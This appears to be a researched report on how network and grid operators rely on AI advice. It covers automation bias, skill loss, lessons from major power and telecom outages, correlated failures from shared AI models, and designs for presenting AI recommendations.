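In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists did worse because they adopted a wrong AI prediction in 12 of 5,264 readings, or 0.2%. The AI was wrong in only 120 readings, so this happened in 10% of the readings where it could have. The 0.2% is the overall risk with a very accurate AI, so the 10% is the better guide to what happens when the AI is wrong.

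### No such test on network operators

No published study appears to have deliberately given wrong advice to working grid or telecom operators. The evaluation of GridOptions included no poor recommendations. Nakamura and Eguchi collected many faulty answers at ShowNet, but they did not introduce any deliberately or count how many the engineers acted on. BiAn sometimes gave operators a wrong ranking, but nobody has published how often they followed it.

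Network operators may do better than the students because they know their network and are responsible for the result. They may also do worse because they work at night, handle several problems at once and use the same tool for years. A company can use the experiments to identify dangerous situations, but should not use them to estimate its own operators' error rate.

### Rejecting good advice

People also make the opposite error, under-reliance, when they reject correct advice. Chanda and colleagues measured both errors. In 171 cases the doctor was wrong at first and the model was right, and in 61 of these (36%) the doctor did not adopt the right answer. Doctors gave in to bad advice at a similar rate, in 35% of the cases where they could have. But because the model was usually right, rejecting good advice led to more wrong answers (61) than giving in to bad advice (17).

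*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo et al., 2024) found that access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnoses, although the model scored well by itself. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that doctors with AI did better than doctors without it in two later trials, but that neither trial showed doctors with AI doing better than the AI alone.

In control rooms, under-reliance is hard to tell from good judgement. Swissgrid's operators hardly used the advisory version of Optimizer, but the company has not published how good the tool's recommendations were. The engineer who tested ACAT ignored much of its advice, often for good reason. Under-reliance also leaves fewer traces than over-reliance. A wrong plan that causes an outage leads to a report, but if an operator rejects a good switching plan and pays a power plant to change its output instead, the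 grid stays safe and nobody investigates.

### How a better AI can let more errors through

The number of errors that reach the network depends on both the AI and the people who check it:

wrong advice that gets through = wrong advice × (1 − share checked × share of errors caught)

More wrong proposals can reach the network after an AI improves if operators check its proposals less often. Suppose 2 of every 100 proposals are wrong, operators check 90% of all proposals, and a check catches 80% of errors. Then, on average, 2 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.8) = 0.56 wrong proposals per 100 get through. If the AI improves so that only 1 in 100 is wrong, but operators notice that it is almost always right and check only 30%, the average rises to 1 × (1 − 0.3 × 0.8) = 0.76.

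These values are assumptions, not measurements. Under them, operators using the better AI could reduce their checking to 55% of proposals before more errors got through than with the first AI. The quality of the checks matters as much as their frequency. If half the errors came from faulty data that the check also used, a check would catch only 40% of errors. With the first AI, 1.28 wrong proposals would then get through instead of 0.56, even if operators checked as often as before.

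The formula assumes that operators are equally likely to check right and wrong proposals. If wrong ones often look odd, fewer will get through. The formula also leaves out under-reliance, where operators reject good advice. If they reject 5% of the 98 good proposals, they lose about five useful actions while letting through 0.56 wrong ones. Whether this trade-off is acceptable depends on the consequences. For example, rejecting five good switching plans may mean some extra payments to power plants, while accepting one wrong plan may black out a town.

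### Is human approval a safeguard?

Companies often respond to worries about AI errors by requiring a person to approve every action. The most automated aid in the space-capsule experiments worked this way. Participants refused the wrong diagnosis in 9 of 14 cases in the first experiment and in 77 of 88 in the second. Approval therefore stops many errors but misses some, and how many it misses depends on who is approving. Participants who had already seen the aid fail refused the wrong diagnosis in 42 of 44 cases.

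Operators using GridOptions carry out every action themselves instead of only approving it. This may maintain their skills, but it does not clearly protect them from wrong advice. In the first experiment, participants who carried out the aid's recommended actions by hand accepted the wrong diagnosis at least as often as those who only had to approve them, although groups of 14 are too small to rule out a difference.

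Adding a second approver may not help much. Stein cites an experiment in which teams were no better than individuals at noticing problems that the automation had not flagged. Each person can assume that someone else has checked. People who felt personally accountable made fewer errors of both kinds, but requiring people to follow a procedure did not have the same effect.

An approval step can also fail when the operator recognises the error. On 9 November 2016, inconsistent data disrupted the conventional, non-AI market software that CAISO uses to schedule power plants in California. According to CAISO's own account, *November 9, 2016 Frequency Event* (Traweek, 2017), the program had no results for the hour from 13:00 and treated the gap as a reason to shut plants down. At 12:23, it produced a schedule with 313 start-ups and many shutdowns.

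The operator saw that the instructions were wrong and spent an hour trying to block them, but many had already gone out. The abort button worked only if the operator clicked it before a countdown ended. When the operator tried to abort, the broadcast stopped but the instructions still went to the market system. The displays also responded slowly, and the operator had to cancel instructions by telephone. By 13:45, CAISO was 3,227 MW short and the grid's frequency had dropped to 59.834 Hz, below its normal 60 Hz. The regional coordinator ordered CAISO to disconnect 1,000 MW of customer demand, then withdrew the order seven minutes later as supply recovered. CAISO later trained its operators to use the abort button in time and planned an emergency screen with only the critical buttons.

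## Do operators lose the skill to run the network themselves?

An operator who rejects an AI's advice has to solve the problem without it, and so does the whole shift when the AI breaks down. Nobody knows whether operators could still do this after years of using AI, because no published study appears to have compared their unaided skill before and after. Studies of doctors conflict on whether using AI erodes unaided skill. The evidence that people learn less when an AI does the work for them is stronger, but it comes from programmers and students.

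### Why taking over gets harder

The concern that automation erodes operators' skills is older than today's AI. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) examined industrial plants where machines had taken over routine control and operators mainly watched and stepped in when something failed. She pointed out that stepping in takes more skill than ordinary work, because something is already wrong, yet operators get less practice than they did before automation.

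An experienced plant operator can bring a process to a new level in a few smooth steps, but one who is out of practice overshoots, overcorrects and makes the process swing. It is then hard to tell whether the swings come from a fault or from the operator's corrections. Knowledge also fades without practice, because people recall best what they use often. Bainbridge argued that operators gain a working knowledge of a plant only by acting on it and seeing the results.

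Operators take much longer to rebuild a lost skill than to regain situation awareness. Operators who ran plants by hand often arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has lost track can catch up in about that time, if there is time during the emergency.

Bainbridge also noted that following a computer's advice gives people no practice in thinking a problem through. GridOptions users, for example, still diagnose the congestion and choose a plan, but they no longer have to search for switching actions, so that is probably the skill they are most likely to lose.

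### Forgetting, never learning and losing staff

Experienced operators may lose skills they no longer use. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) summarises research showing that mental skills fade faster than physical ones. For instance, airline pilots who rely on automation retain their skill at handling the controls better than the mental skills that manual flight requires. Network operation is almost entirely mental work, so it is probably more vulnerable to skill loss than flying.

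New operators may never learn to run the network themselves. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her time depended on operators who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would lack their skills. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) extends the warning to AI agents. A company might not notice the loss for years, until the last people who learned the job without AI retire.

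Staff cuts remove knowledge all at once, including the local knowledge that grid operators rely on. Refresher courses help people who have forgotten something, but they can't restore knowledge that none of the remaining employees have.

### From ten incidents a week to one

AI could take away much of the practice operators get from handling incidents. At Alibaba Cloud, 202 incidents reach operators in a typical week. If 20 engineers shared them equally (an assumption, not a company figure), each would handle about ten. If AI resolved 90% of the incidents, each engineer would handle about one a week.

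Each engineer would see rare faults much less often. If a type of fault causes 2% of incidents, it occurs about four times a week, and each engineer handles it roughly once every five weeks. After a 90% cut, each engineer would handle it about once a year.

The remaining incidents would also be harder than average. Wang and colleagues found that BiAn ranked the right device first in 95.7% of the incidents whose cause operators had found within a minute, about 93% of those that had taken one to five minutes, and a smaller share of those that had taken longer.

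A NOC that runs day and night needs more engineers than the remaining incidents can give enough practice. The company could keep everyone at ten incidents a week by employing two engineers instead of 20, but two people working 40 hours each would cover only 80 of the 168 hours in a week.

Engineers can practise less and still keep their skills. At Alibaba Cloud, self-healing deals with 2,377 anomalies a week, which leaves each of the 20 engineers with about ten problems a week instead of 129, and they can evidently still diagnose faults. It is unknown whether one a week would be enough, and the answer probably depends on how much the faults differ. BiAn has not caused such a drop, since it only ranks suspects and engineers still handle every incident, but they may get less practice at searching for the fault.

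### Little direct evidence from networks

There is little evidence so far because AI has not been in control rooms for long. In 2025, Leyli-abadi and colleagues described AI decision support for TSOs as still in its infancy. The studies of BiAn and ShowNet did not test unaided skill. In the space-capsule experiments, Manzey and colleagues found that only the group with the most automated aid had problems returning to manual work, but those participants were students who had used it for only hours.

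Swissgrid would be a good place to study whether operators lose this skill. Its operators activated control energy themselves for decades, but since 2025 they have mostly checked the software's work. The company could ask them to do the old task in a simulator once a year and compare the results.

### Doctors before and after AI

The best-known measurement of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres, each of whom had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021, the centres introduced an AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen, but used it only on some days. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the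 three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

Before they started using AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, on days without AI, they found one in 22.4% of 648. The later patients were slightly younger, which lowers the expected rate, but more of them were men, which raises it. After adjusting for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower.

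The comparison was not randomised, so something else may have changed over those months. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study does not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects what they find. Doctors who hurried would have found less without losing any skill. Zhou also cites a study in which doctors' eyes moved across the screen less when they used such an AI. A habit of waiting for the AI's marks could explain the fall, and it might be easier to reverse than a true loss of skill.

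The average number of adenomas found per examination also fell, from 0.54 to 0.43, about the same proportion as the main result. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) relays a further objection, that this fall was not statistically significant, which is hard to reconcile with real skill loss. The objection is fairly weak, because the average is a noisier measure and a study of this size could easily miss a real change. The number of advanced adenomas did not change at all.

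A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The table shows how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
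| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the rise from 31.9% to 39.5% was statistically significant. The less experienced doctors did better while they had the AI. Afterwards, their performance was almost the same as before they had it, once the analysis allowed for differences between individual doctors.

The trial could have missed a loss of skill. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The less experienced group had also gained well over a year of experience by then, which may have hidden a decline. The experienced doctors found no more with the AI than without it, so they may hardly have relied on it.

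Pedersen and colleagues suggest another explanation for the different results. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so the loss of skill may be temporary. That would reassure a hospital that gives up its AI more than it would a control room. If a control room's AI tool fails, the operators will have been using it the day before, like the Polish doctors, and will have no time to recover their skill.

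### Programmers who learned with an assistant

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran a randomised experiment on learning in which 52 programmers did two tasks with Trio, a software library that none of them had used. Half could ask an AI assistant that was able to write the complete solution. All were told to work as fast as possible and had up to 35 minutes, then took a quiz without AI.

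The group with AI averaged 50% and the group without it 67% (InfoQ, 2026). A difference this large would arise by chance only about 1% of the time. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, which could easily be chance, though four people without AI ran out of time on the second task. The widest gap was in questions about finding errors in code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them on their own. Troubleshooting a network is similar work, so this gap is the most relevant result for a NOC.

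The researchers also watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked.

| What they asked the AI to do | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the code, then answer questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Write the code and explain it | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Explain concepts only | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
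| Answer questions at first, then write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Find errors and check the code, again and again | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the programmers without AI, so the entire loss was among the others. But participants chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked for explanations may already have been keener to learn.

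The quiz came right after the tasks, so it didn't measure what people remembered a month later. More than half the participants had at least seven years of coding experience, but the tool was new to all of them. The results are therefore evidence about newcomers failing to learn, and the experiment didn't test whether experts forget skills they already have.

### Can AI teach operators instead?

The same assistant can give an answer or help someone find it. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) describes an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which students practised with GPT-4 in four 90-minute sessions. Those with unrestricted access scored 17% lower on later exams without AI. A version that gave hints instead of answers removed the loss. The junior engineers at ShowNet mostly asked their chatbot for explanations, which is more promising for learning than asking for answers.

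There is little evidence that using AI improves people's skills, as opposed to preventing their loss. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that doctors who trained with AI later did better colonoscopies, but the study was retrospective and included only six doctors. Ordinary recommendations with explanations do not seem to build people's skills. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) reports better results when the AI explains why its choice differs from the one a person would probably have made. A grid tool could, for example, show why the switching action an operator would normally try first doesn't work today.

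AI can also preserve what experts know. BiAn follows its operators' written procedures, and its developers use a language model to extract further lessons from past incidents. Among incidents that BiAn did not consistently get right, these lessons raised its accuracy on new cases from 36.7% to 50.0%. Junior operators can still read a written procedure after its author leaves, but it contains only what the author could put into words. The lessons also depend on operators working out the true cause after each incident, so if operators lose that ability, BiAn loses its source of reliable answers.

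Past incidents could serve as exercises too. Wang and colleagues replayed the 22-minute router failure for BiAn, and a trainer could replay it for a new engineer without showing the answer. A language model could then change which device fails or the order of the alarms, but a simulator would have to check that the new case is physically possible. The company would need to plan to keep the data, because Alibaba Cloud, for example, deletes operational data after a set period unless someone extracts it. No published trial appears to show that operators who train on AI-generated scenarios handle real faults better.

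### Simulator hours, shifts without AI and deciding first

Other industries require regular practice. According to Gan and Gan, a US reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts per quarter, or complete 40 supervised hours before returning to duty. An airline pilot needs three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days. In a test of 126 airline pilots, recent practice was a better predictor than total flying experience of how well they flew an approach by hand. This supports frequent practice, although pilots who fly well by hand may also choose to do it more often.

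People can make mistakes in a simulator without doing harm, and in medicine simulators have taught some specific skills better than traditional training. But they can't prepare people for faults that nobody has thought of. Bainbridge therefore recommended teaching general problem-solving strategies, and saw an irony in training operators to follow instructions when their job is to cope with what the instructions don't cover.

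Practice takes some of the time that AI saves. If AI resolved 182 of Alibaba Cloud's 202 weekly incidents, and each would have taken one engineer ten minutes to diagnose, it would save about 30 hours a week. An hour of weekly simulator practice for each of 20 engineers would take 20 of those hours. The company would still benefit from shorter outages, but it could not use most of the saved hours to justify cutting staff. Bainbridge called it perhaps the final irony that the most successful automation, which rarely needs manual intervention, may require the most spending on operator training.

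Working some shifts without AI is simpler, and Bainbridge suggested a short period of manual control in every shift. In the Polish study, however, doctors still did 47% of the examinations without AI after it was introduced, and their detection rate in those examinations fell anyway. It might have fallen further without this practice, but the practice evidently did not fully prevent the decline. Manual work may also be expensive in a network. Wang and colleagues cite a report that large outages can cost a company $1 million an hour, so five extra minutes of searching would cost about $83,000. A NOC could limit manual work to minor incidents, but then operators would get no practice on serious ones.

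Operators could keep the AI but make their own decision before seeing its advice. For example, an engineer would name the most suspicious device before opening BiAn's list. BiAn usually has its answer ready by the time the operators get online, so the company would have to deliberately delay showing it, perhaps for a minute or two. Budzyń and colleagues mention such techniques only as a subject for future research. The closest evidence that making people think first protects their skills comes from the students who got hints instead of answers, but they were preparing for exams rather than running a network.

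### Why companies may let skills decline

Gan and Gan use a mathematical model to show why a sensible company might cut back on practice. As an automated checker improves, skilled staff add less while it works, so the company gains less from keeping them in practice. In their example, a company with an excellent checker detects 99.3% of errors but stops routine practice, and when the checker fails, its staff detect only 21.5%. A company with a poorer checker detects 86.8% while it works and 75.0% when it first fails. The values are assumptions, but the reasoning applies to any company that counts the daily cost of practice and gives little weight to a rare emergency.

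Hospital staff describe the same pressure in *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026). Some felt they had become less sharp at planning and checking by hand since they began using AI. When colleagues raised these concerns, an administrator replied, "Good luck selling that when we're 15% faster."

Retraining staff after a failure does not help them handle that failure. Suppose skill shrinks by 10% a month without practice, and new training takes four months to work. By the fourth month, after three months of decline, staff have about 73% of the skill they started with (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). To have enough skill in that month, they must start with about 37% more than they need (1 ÷ 0.73 ≈ 1.37).

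A company can check whether its operators are losing skill by having them diagnose past incidents without AI, once before it introduces the tool and regularly afterwards. Course hours are a poor substitute for this test, and merely encouraging manual practice may achieve little. In 2013 the US aviation regulator encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often, but three years later government auditors found that the regulator was poorly placed to determine how often pilots did so.

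## How do errors spread beyond one control room?

When operators miss a fault or cannot repair it, people far outside their control room may suffer. Inquiries into three large outages, in 2003, 2022 and 2025, describe how this happened. Machine learning did not cause any of them, but they are relevant to AI because in each case operators or engineers relied on a system that misled them or stopped working when they needed it.

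### 2003: the alarms stopped without warning

On 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. A joint US-Canadian task force traced the blackout's origin to Ohio and the control room of FirstEnergy, a grid company. At 14:14, the alarm software there stopped working, and nothing on the operators' screens showed that it had failed. Between 15:05 and 15:41, three high-voltage lines sagged into trees and disconnected. The operators saw no alarms and believed the grid was working normally.

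The operators had other warnings. Neighbouring companies telephoned about odd readings, but the operators trusted their own displays. FirstEnergy's computer staff restarted the failed servers but did not check with the operators whether the alarms were working again. The regional coordinator, which should have provided a second check, had trouble with its own state estimator for much of the afternoon.

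At 16:05 another major line failed, and the collapse then spread too fast for anyone to stop. The task force concluded that cutting off about 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron before that failure could have prevented the collapse. The operators had almost two hours to act after the alarms failed, but for most of that time they did not know they had a problem. If the system had sent a regular test alarm, they would have noticed when it stopped.

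### 2022: Rogers lost the network it needed for the repair

The change that Rogers' algorithm wrongly rated as low risk shut down the company's whole network. At 4:43 on 8 July 2022, staff deleted a filter from the distribution routers, which pass customers' traffic to the core routers. The filter had limited how much routing information (lists of the paths that data can take) reached the core. Without it, the core routers received more than they could process, and by 4:58 they had stopped carrying traffic. More than 12 million customers lost service.

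Engineers could see that the network was down, but not why. According to the CRTC, they normally reached the routers through a management network that ran over the same core. The NOC had no backup connection from another company, and most staff had only Rogers phones. Staff took just over two hours to reach the NOC. Nearly five hours after the outage began, Rogers was sending other companies' SIM cards to remote sites so that its engineers could talk to each other.

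Rogers staff needed about 14 hours to find the cause of the outage. At first they had no error logs, and the company had made several changes that night, so they did not know which one to reverse. They concentrated on the core routers, which had crashed, but the fault was in the distribution routers.

A limit on the routing information that a core router accepts would have prevented the outage, and a separate management network would have shortened it. Rogers has since added both, along with a risk algorithm that would have rated the change as high risk. The inquiry warns that the algorithm is complex and that its effectiveness can only be judged in use.

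Some emergency calls failed because many phones stayed connected to Rogers' masts, which were still transmitting, instead of switching to another company's network. More of these calls would probably have got through if the masts had stopped transmitting.

### 2025: two alerts that looked like routine work

Something similar happened to the Australian telecom company Optus on 18 September 2025. Optus had asked its contractor Nokia to upgrade a firewall, a device that filters traffic. An engineer had doubts about the plan and isolated the equipment first as a precaution. This closed a gateway that carried calls, and nobody redirected the emergency calls that used it. Two people died after failing to reach emergency services, according to The Nightly's *Singtel flags Optus minority stake sale as telco faces pressure*.

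The table is based on an account, reproduced in TelSoc's *News and Events*, of the independent review that Optus' board commissioned from the executive Kerry Schott.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| Shortly after midnight | Nokia closes the gateway, and emergency calls begin to fail |
| Minutes later | Nokia dismisses a first alert as a result of the planned work |
| About half an hour later | After a second alert, Optus asks whether the work is the cause, but nobody investigates |
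| From 10:13 | Five customers report, over four hours, that they cannot reach emergency services |
| 13:31 | The South Australian ambulance service notifies Optus |
| 13:51 | Optus declares a major incident |
| 14:20 | Optus tells Nokia to reopen the gateway, and service returns within minutes |

Of 605 attempted emergency calls, 150 connected. Ordinary calls soon took another route, so the national figures Optus was watching looked normal. Engineers who checked the work afterwards overlooked a rising rate of failed calls. Monitoring by state would have exposed the fault much earlier, as would automatic test calls, which Optus has since expanded. Optus said in an early statement, later released by the Australian Department of Infrastructure, that no alarms had alerted it to the failed emergency calls. The review found the two dismissed alerts afterwards.

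Telstra, the rival company that answers Australia's emergency calls and passes them on, saw nothing unusual either. iTnews' *Telstra emergency call ops did not spot Optus triple zero outage* reports that Telstra found no evidence of failed calls in its systems. The blocked calls never reached Telstra, so its systems would not have recorded them.

An earlier repair probably made the Optus outage worse. Some Google phones had been unable to retry failed emergency calls, so Optus had tried to speed up retries by cutting the time limit for connecting from 600 seconds to 10. During the outage, the shorter limit seems to have made phones less likely to reach another company's network, and only 66 calls got through on one. Optus has gone back to 600 seconds.

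Schott blamed "a lack of care about a critical service" and poor adherence to procedure. The blog post *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus* (2025) objects that the engineer followed the chosen procedure exactly, and that three reviewers had approved it. This objection is slightly overstated, since some engineers had also skipped planning meetings. But the post also points out that the review does not explain why Nokia picked an old procedure without a step for redirecting calls, or why the alerts seemed harmless at the time. A company would have to know both to prevent a repeat, whether or not it uses AI. The regulator, ACMA (2026), has taken Optus' mobile business to court, alleging breaches on 1,005 occasions.

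### Would an AI tool have caught these faults?

An AI tool can only work with the data it receives. In 2003, an assistant that read FirstEnergy's alarm list would have found it empty and might have reported no problems. An assistant that read the measurements directly might have detected that lines were out of service. At Rogers, a tool like BiAn would have had no alerts to rank, because the engineers could not get the logs. If the tool had run on a remote server, they might not have been able to open it.

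The Optus outage is the most instructive for AI, because the alerts arrived but Nokia's engineers wrongly attributed them to the upgrade. After the Rogers outage, the CRTC's inquiry recommended software that suppresses unnecessary alarms during every type of network change. This would help engineers who face a flood of alarms, but a model trained on earlier upgrades, in which such alerts had usually been harmless, would probably have made the same mistake as Nokia's engineers. If it had also hidden the alerts, Optus would not even have asked about them.

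AI could have helped more with the planning. None of the programme's six previous upgrades of this type of firewall had involved closing a gateway. Software that compares each request with past ones, as CAISO's agents do for power outages, could have flagged the difference days in advance. Someone would still have had to act on the flag, and Optus engineers had already raised doubts that went no further.

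Comparing a change with past changes can also mislead, as it did at Rogers, because deleting a routing filter is dangerous however well the earlier phases went. An AI reviewer that learns mainly from whether past changes succeeded could repeat Rogers' mistake. It would be safer for the reviewer to look at what the change does and what depends on it. In related advice on automation in general, the CRTC's inquiry recommended that Rogers keep auditing its new tools so that they do not cause outages themselves.

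### Ninety seconds in Spain and Portugal

Operators at Rogers and Optus had hours to find the fault, but operators of the Spanish and Portuguese grids had almost no time when those grids collapsed on 28 April 2025. The first power plants disconnected at 12:32, and the cascade took about 90 seconds, according to Digital Substation. Spain lost 25,638 MW and Portugal 5,900 MW, the entire demand of both countries. Restoring power took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain.

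In its final report, a 49-member panel found many interacting causes, including oscillations, gaps in voltage control, and power plants that reduced their output quickly or disconnected (ENTSO-E, 2026). Maturana and Blackburn (2026) report that the panel called it a "perfect storm" and pointed to the system's inability to control excessive voltage. A plant that disconnects can no longer help hold the voltage down, so one loss can lead to another.

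No operator could have used advice during those 90 seconds. BiAn took 28 seconds to rank the suspected sources of Alibaba Cloud's router failure, and an equally fast grid tool would have left about a minute to read the advice, check it and act. People cannot approve actions or step in as supervisors in that time, so automatic protection has to be set correctly in advance.

Operators can do more before a collapse than during one. The panel's earlier factual report, quoted in WattClarity's *The ENTSO-E ‘Factual Report’ on ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’*, begins its account at 9:00, three and a half hours before the blackout. A tool that detected a dangerous combination of voltages and oscillations in that period could give operators time to think. No one knows whether a tool would have done so that morning, and training data from ordinary days would contain few such combinations.

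### RAND's simulated grid

A grid may become less stable when many companies use AI tools, even if every tool works as intended. *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game* (Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues, 2025), a study from the American research organisation RAND, tested this idea in a simulation by adapting an existing mathematical model of an electricity system. The players in the model are power producers and load aggregators (companies that manage the consumption of many customers together), not control-room operators.

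In each round, the program picks one player at random, who may change how much power it produces or consumes. Some players may have lost their communication link, and they keep doing what they did before. The researchers judge the result by its total welfare:

welfare = consumers' benefit − production cost − λ × |consumption + losses − production|

The last term penalizes any mismatch between supply and demand, and λ is large enough to make the penalty heavy. Each player's own payoff includes the same penalty.

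Players usually choose the option with the best payoff. The probability that a player chooses an option is proportional to e^(T × payoff), so a higher T makes the best option more likely. If two options have payoffs of 10 and 8 and T is 1, the player picks the better one about 88% of the time.

Tapia and colleagues gave some players "AI" in four separate versions of the experiment. In one version, players with AI could choose from all their possible actions, while the others could only make small changes to their current output or consumption. In the other three, players with AI acted more often, lost their connection less often, or picked the best option more reliably. The number of players with AI ranged from one to about a dozen of each type, and the researchers ran each case 50 times for 1,000 rounds.

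Only the wider choice of options caused trouble. The table gives approximate levels of welfare, where a number closer to zero is better.

| Players who could choose from all options | Result |
|---|---|
| None | settles at −970,000 |
| A few of each type | settles at about −15,000 |
| Many of each type | more and more runs drift towards −4.5 million |
| All | runs also drift to −4.5 million and do not recover |

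The paper is inconsistent about how many "a few" is, giving three of each type in one place and six in another.

Players with few options steady the system because their mistakes are small. Suppose a producer generates 100 MW and can change its output by only 5 MW. If it makes a bad choice, the next player can easily make up the difference. If it could instead choose any output from 0 to 200 MW, a rare bad choice might leave a gap of 100 MW, and 20 players with small ranges would each have to move by their full 5 MW to close it. The program picks the next player at random, so it may pick one that cannot help or one that makes another large mistake.

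RAND's popular summary gives a different explanation, that companies without AI struggled to make sense of the others' unexpected moves, but the model includes nothing like this. The last row of the table shows that the system also drifts when everyone has the full range of options, which contradicts the idea that the problem is the mixture of players with and without AI.

The result is weak evidence about real AI. In the simulation, AI gives a player more options, but the player chooses among them as erratically as before. The researchers tested better choices in separate runs, which settled without the drift. They never tested more options and better choices together, although a useful AI tool would presumably provide both. The model also has no overloaded lines or cascading failures, and the team could not fully reproduce the results of the model they built on.

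Tapia and colleagues say their findings justify further research, and recommend human oversight of AI or limits on the actions it can take. The simulation supports the limits more directly, because restricting the size of each step keeps a mistake small enough for others to correct, whether a person or a machine makes it.

### When companies share a model

The players in Tapia and colleagues' study make their mistakes independently. Real companies might make the same mistake at the same time if they bought the same AI model or relied on the same data.

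Suppose each of ten grid companies has an AI tool that gives seriously wrong advice on one day in 100. If the tools fail independently, two or more fail on the same day about once in 234 days, and all ten practically never do. If the companies all use the same model and share its flaw, all ten tools fail together on one day in 100. Each company still averages one bad day in 100, so none would notice the difference in its own records.

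Simultaneous failures are more dangerous than isolated ones because companies depend on their neighbours for help. The N-1 rule prepares a grid for the loss of one element, not for ten companies that all overload their lines after following the same advice. Companies that use different models could still fail together if they share a forecast. If several buy the same solar forecast and it is too high, they will all be short of power on the same afternoon.

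Companies would also lose an independent check. In 2003, neighbours noticed the trouble in Ohio before FirstEnergy did. A regional coordinator spotted the disabled failure simulations in the case that NERC described, and an ambulance service alerted Optus. These outsiders could help because they had different information. A coordinator who used the same model as the grid companies might accept the same wrong answer and take the agreement as confirmation.

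Buying from different suppliers may not prevent shared errors. The five language models that Wang and colleagues tried in BiAn had almost the same accuracy, but a company can't tell from that whether they were wrong about the same incidents. It could check by giving two models the same past incidents and counting how often both name the same wrong device. If they nearly always make the same mistakes, paying for a second model adds little protection.

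A shared tool has advantages too. When one company finds an error, the supplier can correct it for everyone, and ten companies together see rare faults more often than one does. Whether sharing is worth the risk depends on how quickly companies report errors to each other and whether each can still work without the tool.

### Power and telecom need each other

Failures can also cross from one sector to the other. In the Rogers outage, the customers who lost connections included energy companies, utilities, and other telecom companies that used Rogers' network to run their own. Rogers pointed out that many critical customers have backup connections. Without one, a grid company may lose measurements from its substations or the ability to switch equipment remotely. The grid can keep running for a while, but operators know less about it and may have to send people out to operate switches.

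Telecom networks also depend on the grid, because mobile masts and routers need electricity. Batteries and generators cover short power cuts but eventually run out. If a mast's battery lasts four hours and the power stays off for 12, as it did in parts of Portugal, phones that rely on that mast have no service for the last eight. By then, the grid company may need those phones to reach its own crews. Operators restart a grid step by step and have to coordinate with power plants, substations and neighbouring companies throughout. A telecom failure can therefore delay the return of power, which prolongs the telecom failure.

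AI adds another dependence if it runs in a distant data centre, because operators then need a working connection to get its advice. They are most likely to lose that connection during a large outage. GridCompanion avoids this problem by running on the grid company's own computers, but any such tool still needs measurements that substations send over communication links.

Companies can look for these dependencies by switching off the phones, the remote connections and the AI tool together in an exercise. The exercise has to be realistic. Rogers held outage drills before July 2022, but none revealed that its engineers relied on the network itself both to access it and to contact each other.

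## How should AI present its advice?

In the Optus outage, two alerts arrived in time, but nobody acted on them. AI advice can also go unheeded, or it can persuade people when it is wrong. No published experiment appears to compare different ways of presenting advice to working network operators. The evidence comes mostly from members of the public doing short online tasks, where explanations often made people more likely to follow advice, whether it was right or wrong.

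### Four ways to present the same advice

Suppose a forecast puts a line at 112% of its limit tomorrow afternoon. The table shows what an operator would see and do under four designs.

| Design | What the operator sees | What the operator must do |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | one switching plan, perhaps with reasons | accept or reject it |
| Options with evidence | several plans, with points for and against each | compare them and choose |
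| Confidence warning | nothing, until the software doubts that its own plan will work | take over and find a solution |
| Exchange | a plan, and controls for limiting the search | set limits and ask again until a plan fits |

*What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) calls the usual approach "recommend and defend" because the software gives one answer and then justifies it. GridOptions already shows several plans with their advantages and drawbacks. Its developers at TenneT say this reduces both over-reliance and under-reliance, but their user evaluation could not test the claim.

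### Evidence for and against each option

Miller proposed "evaluative AI" in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023). The software may filter out unlikely options, but the person decides which ones to examine and asks for the evidence for and against each. For example, a network engineer who suspects that a certain router is at fault would see the alerts that fit this theory and those that don't.

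*From Evidence to Decision* (2024) describes a test in which 302 members of the public judged whether each of 12 houses had a low, medium or high price. The AI model was wrong about six of the houses.

| What people saw | Agreed with a wrong prediction | Disagreed with a right one |
|---|---|---|
| The prediction and an explanation | 73.9% | 17.8% |
| The explanation only | 54.2% | 41.3% |
| Evidence for and against every price level | 53.3% | 24.4% |

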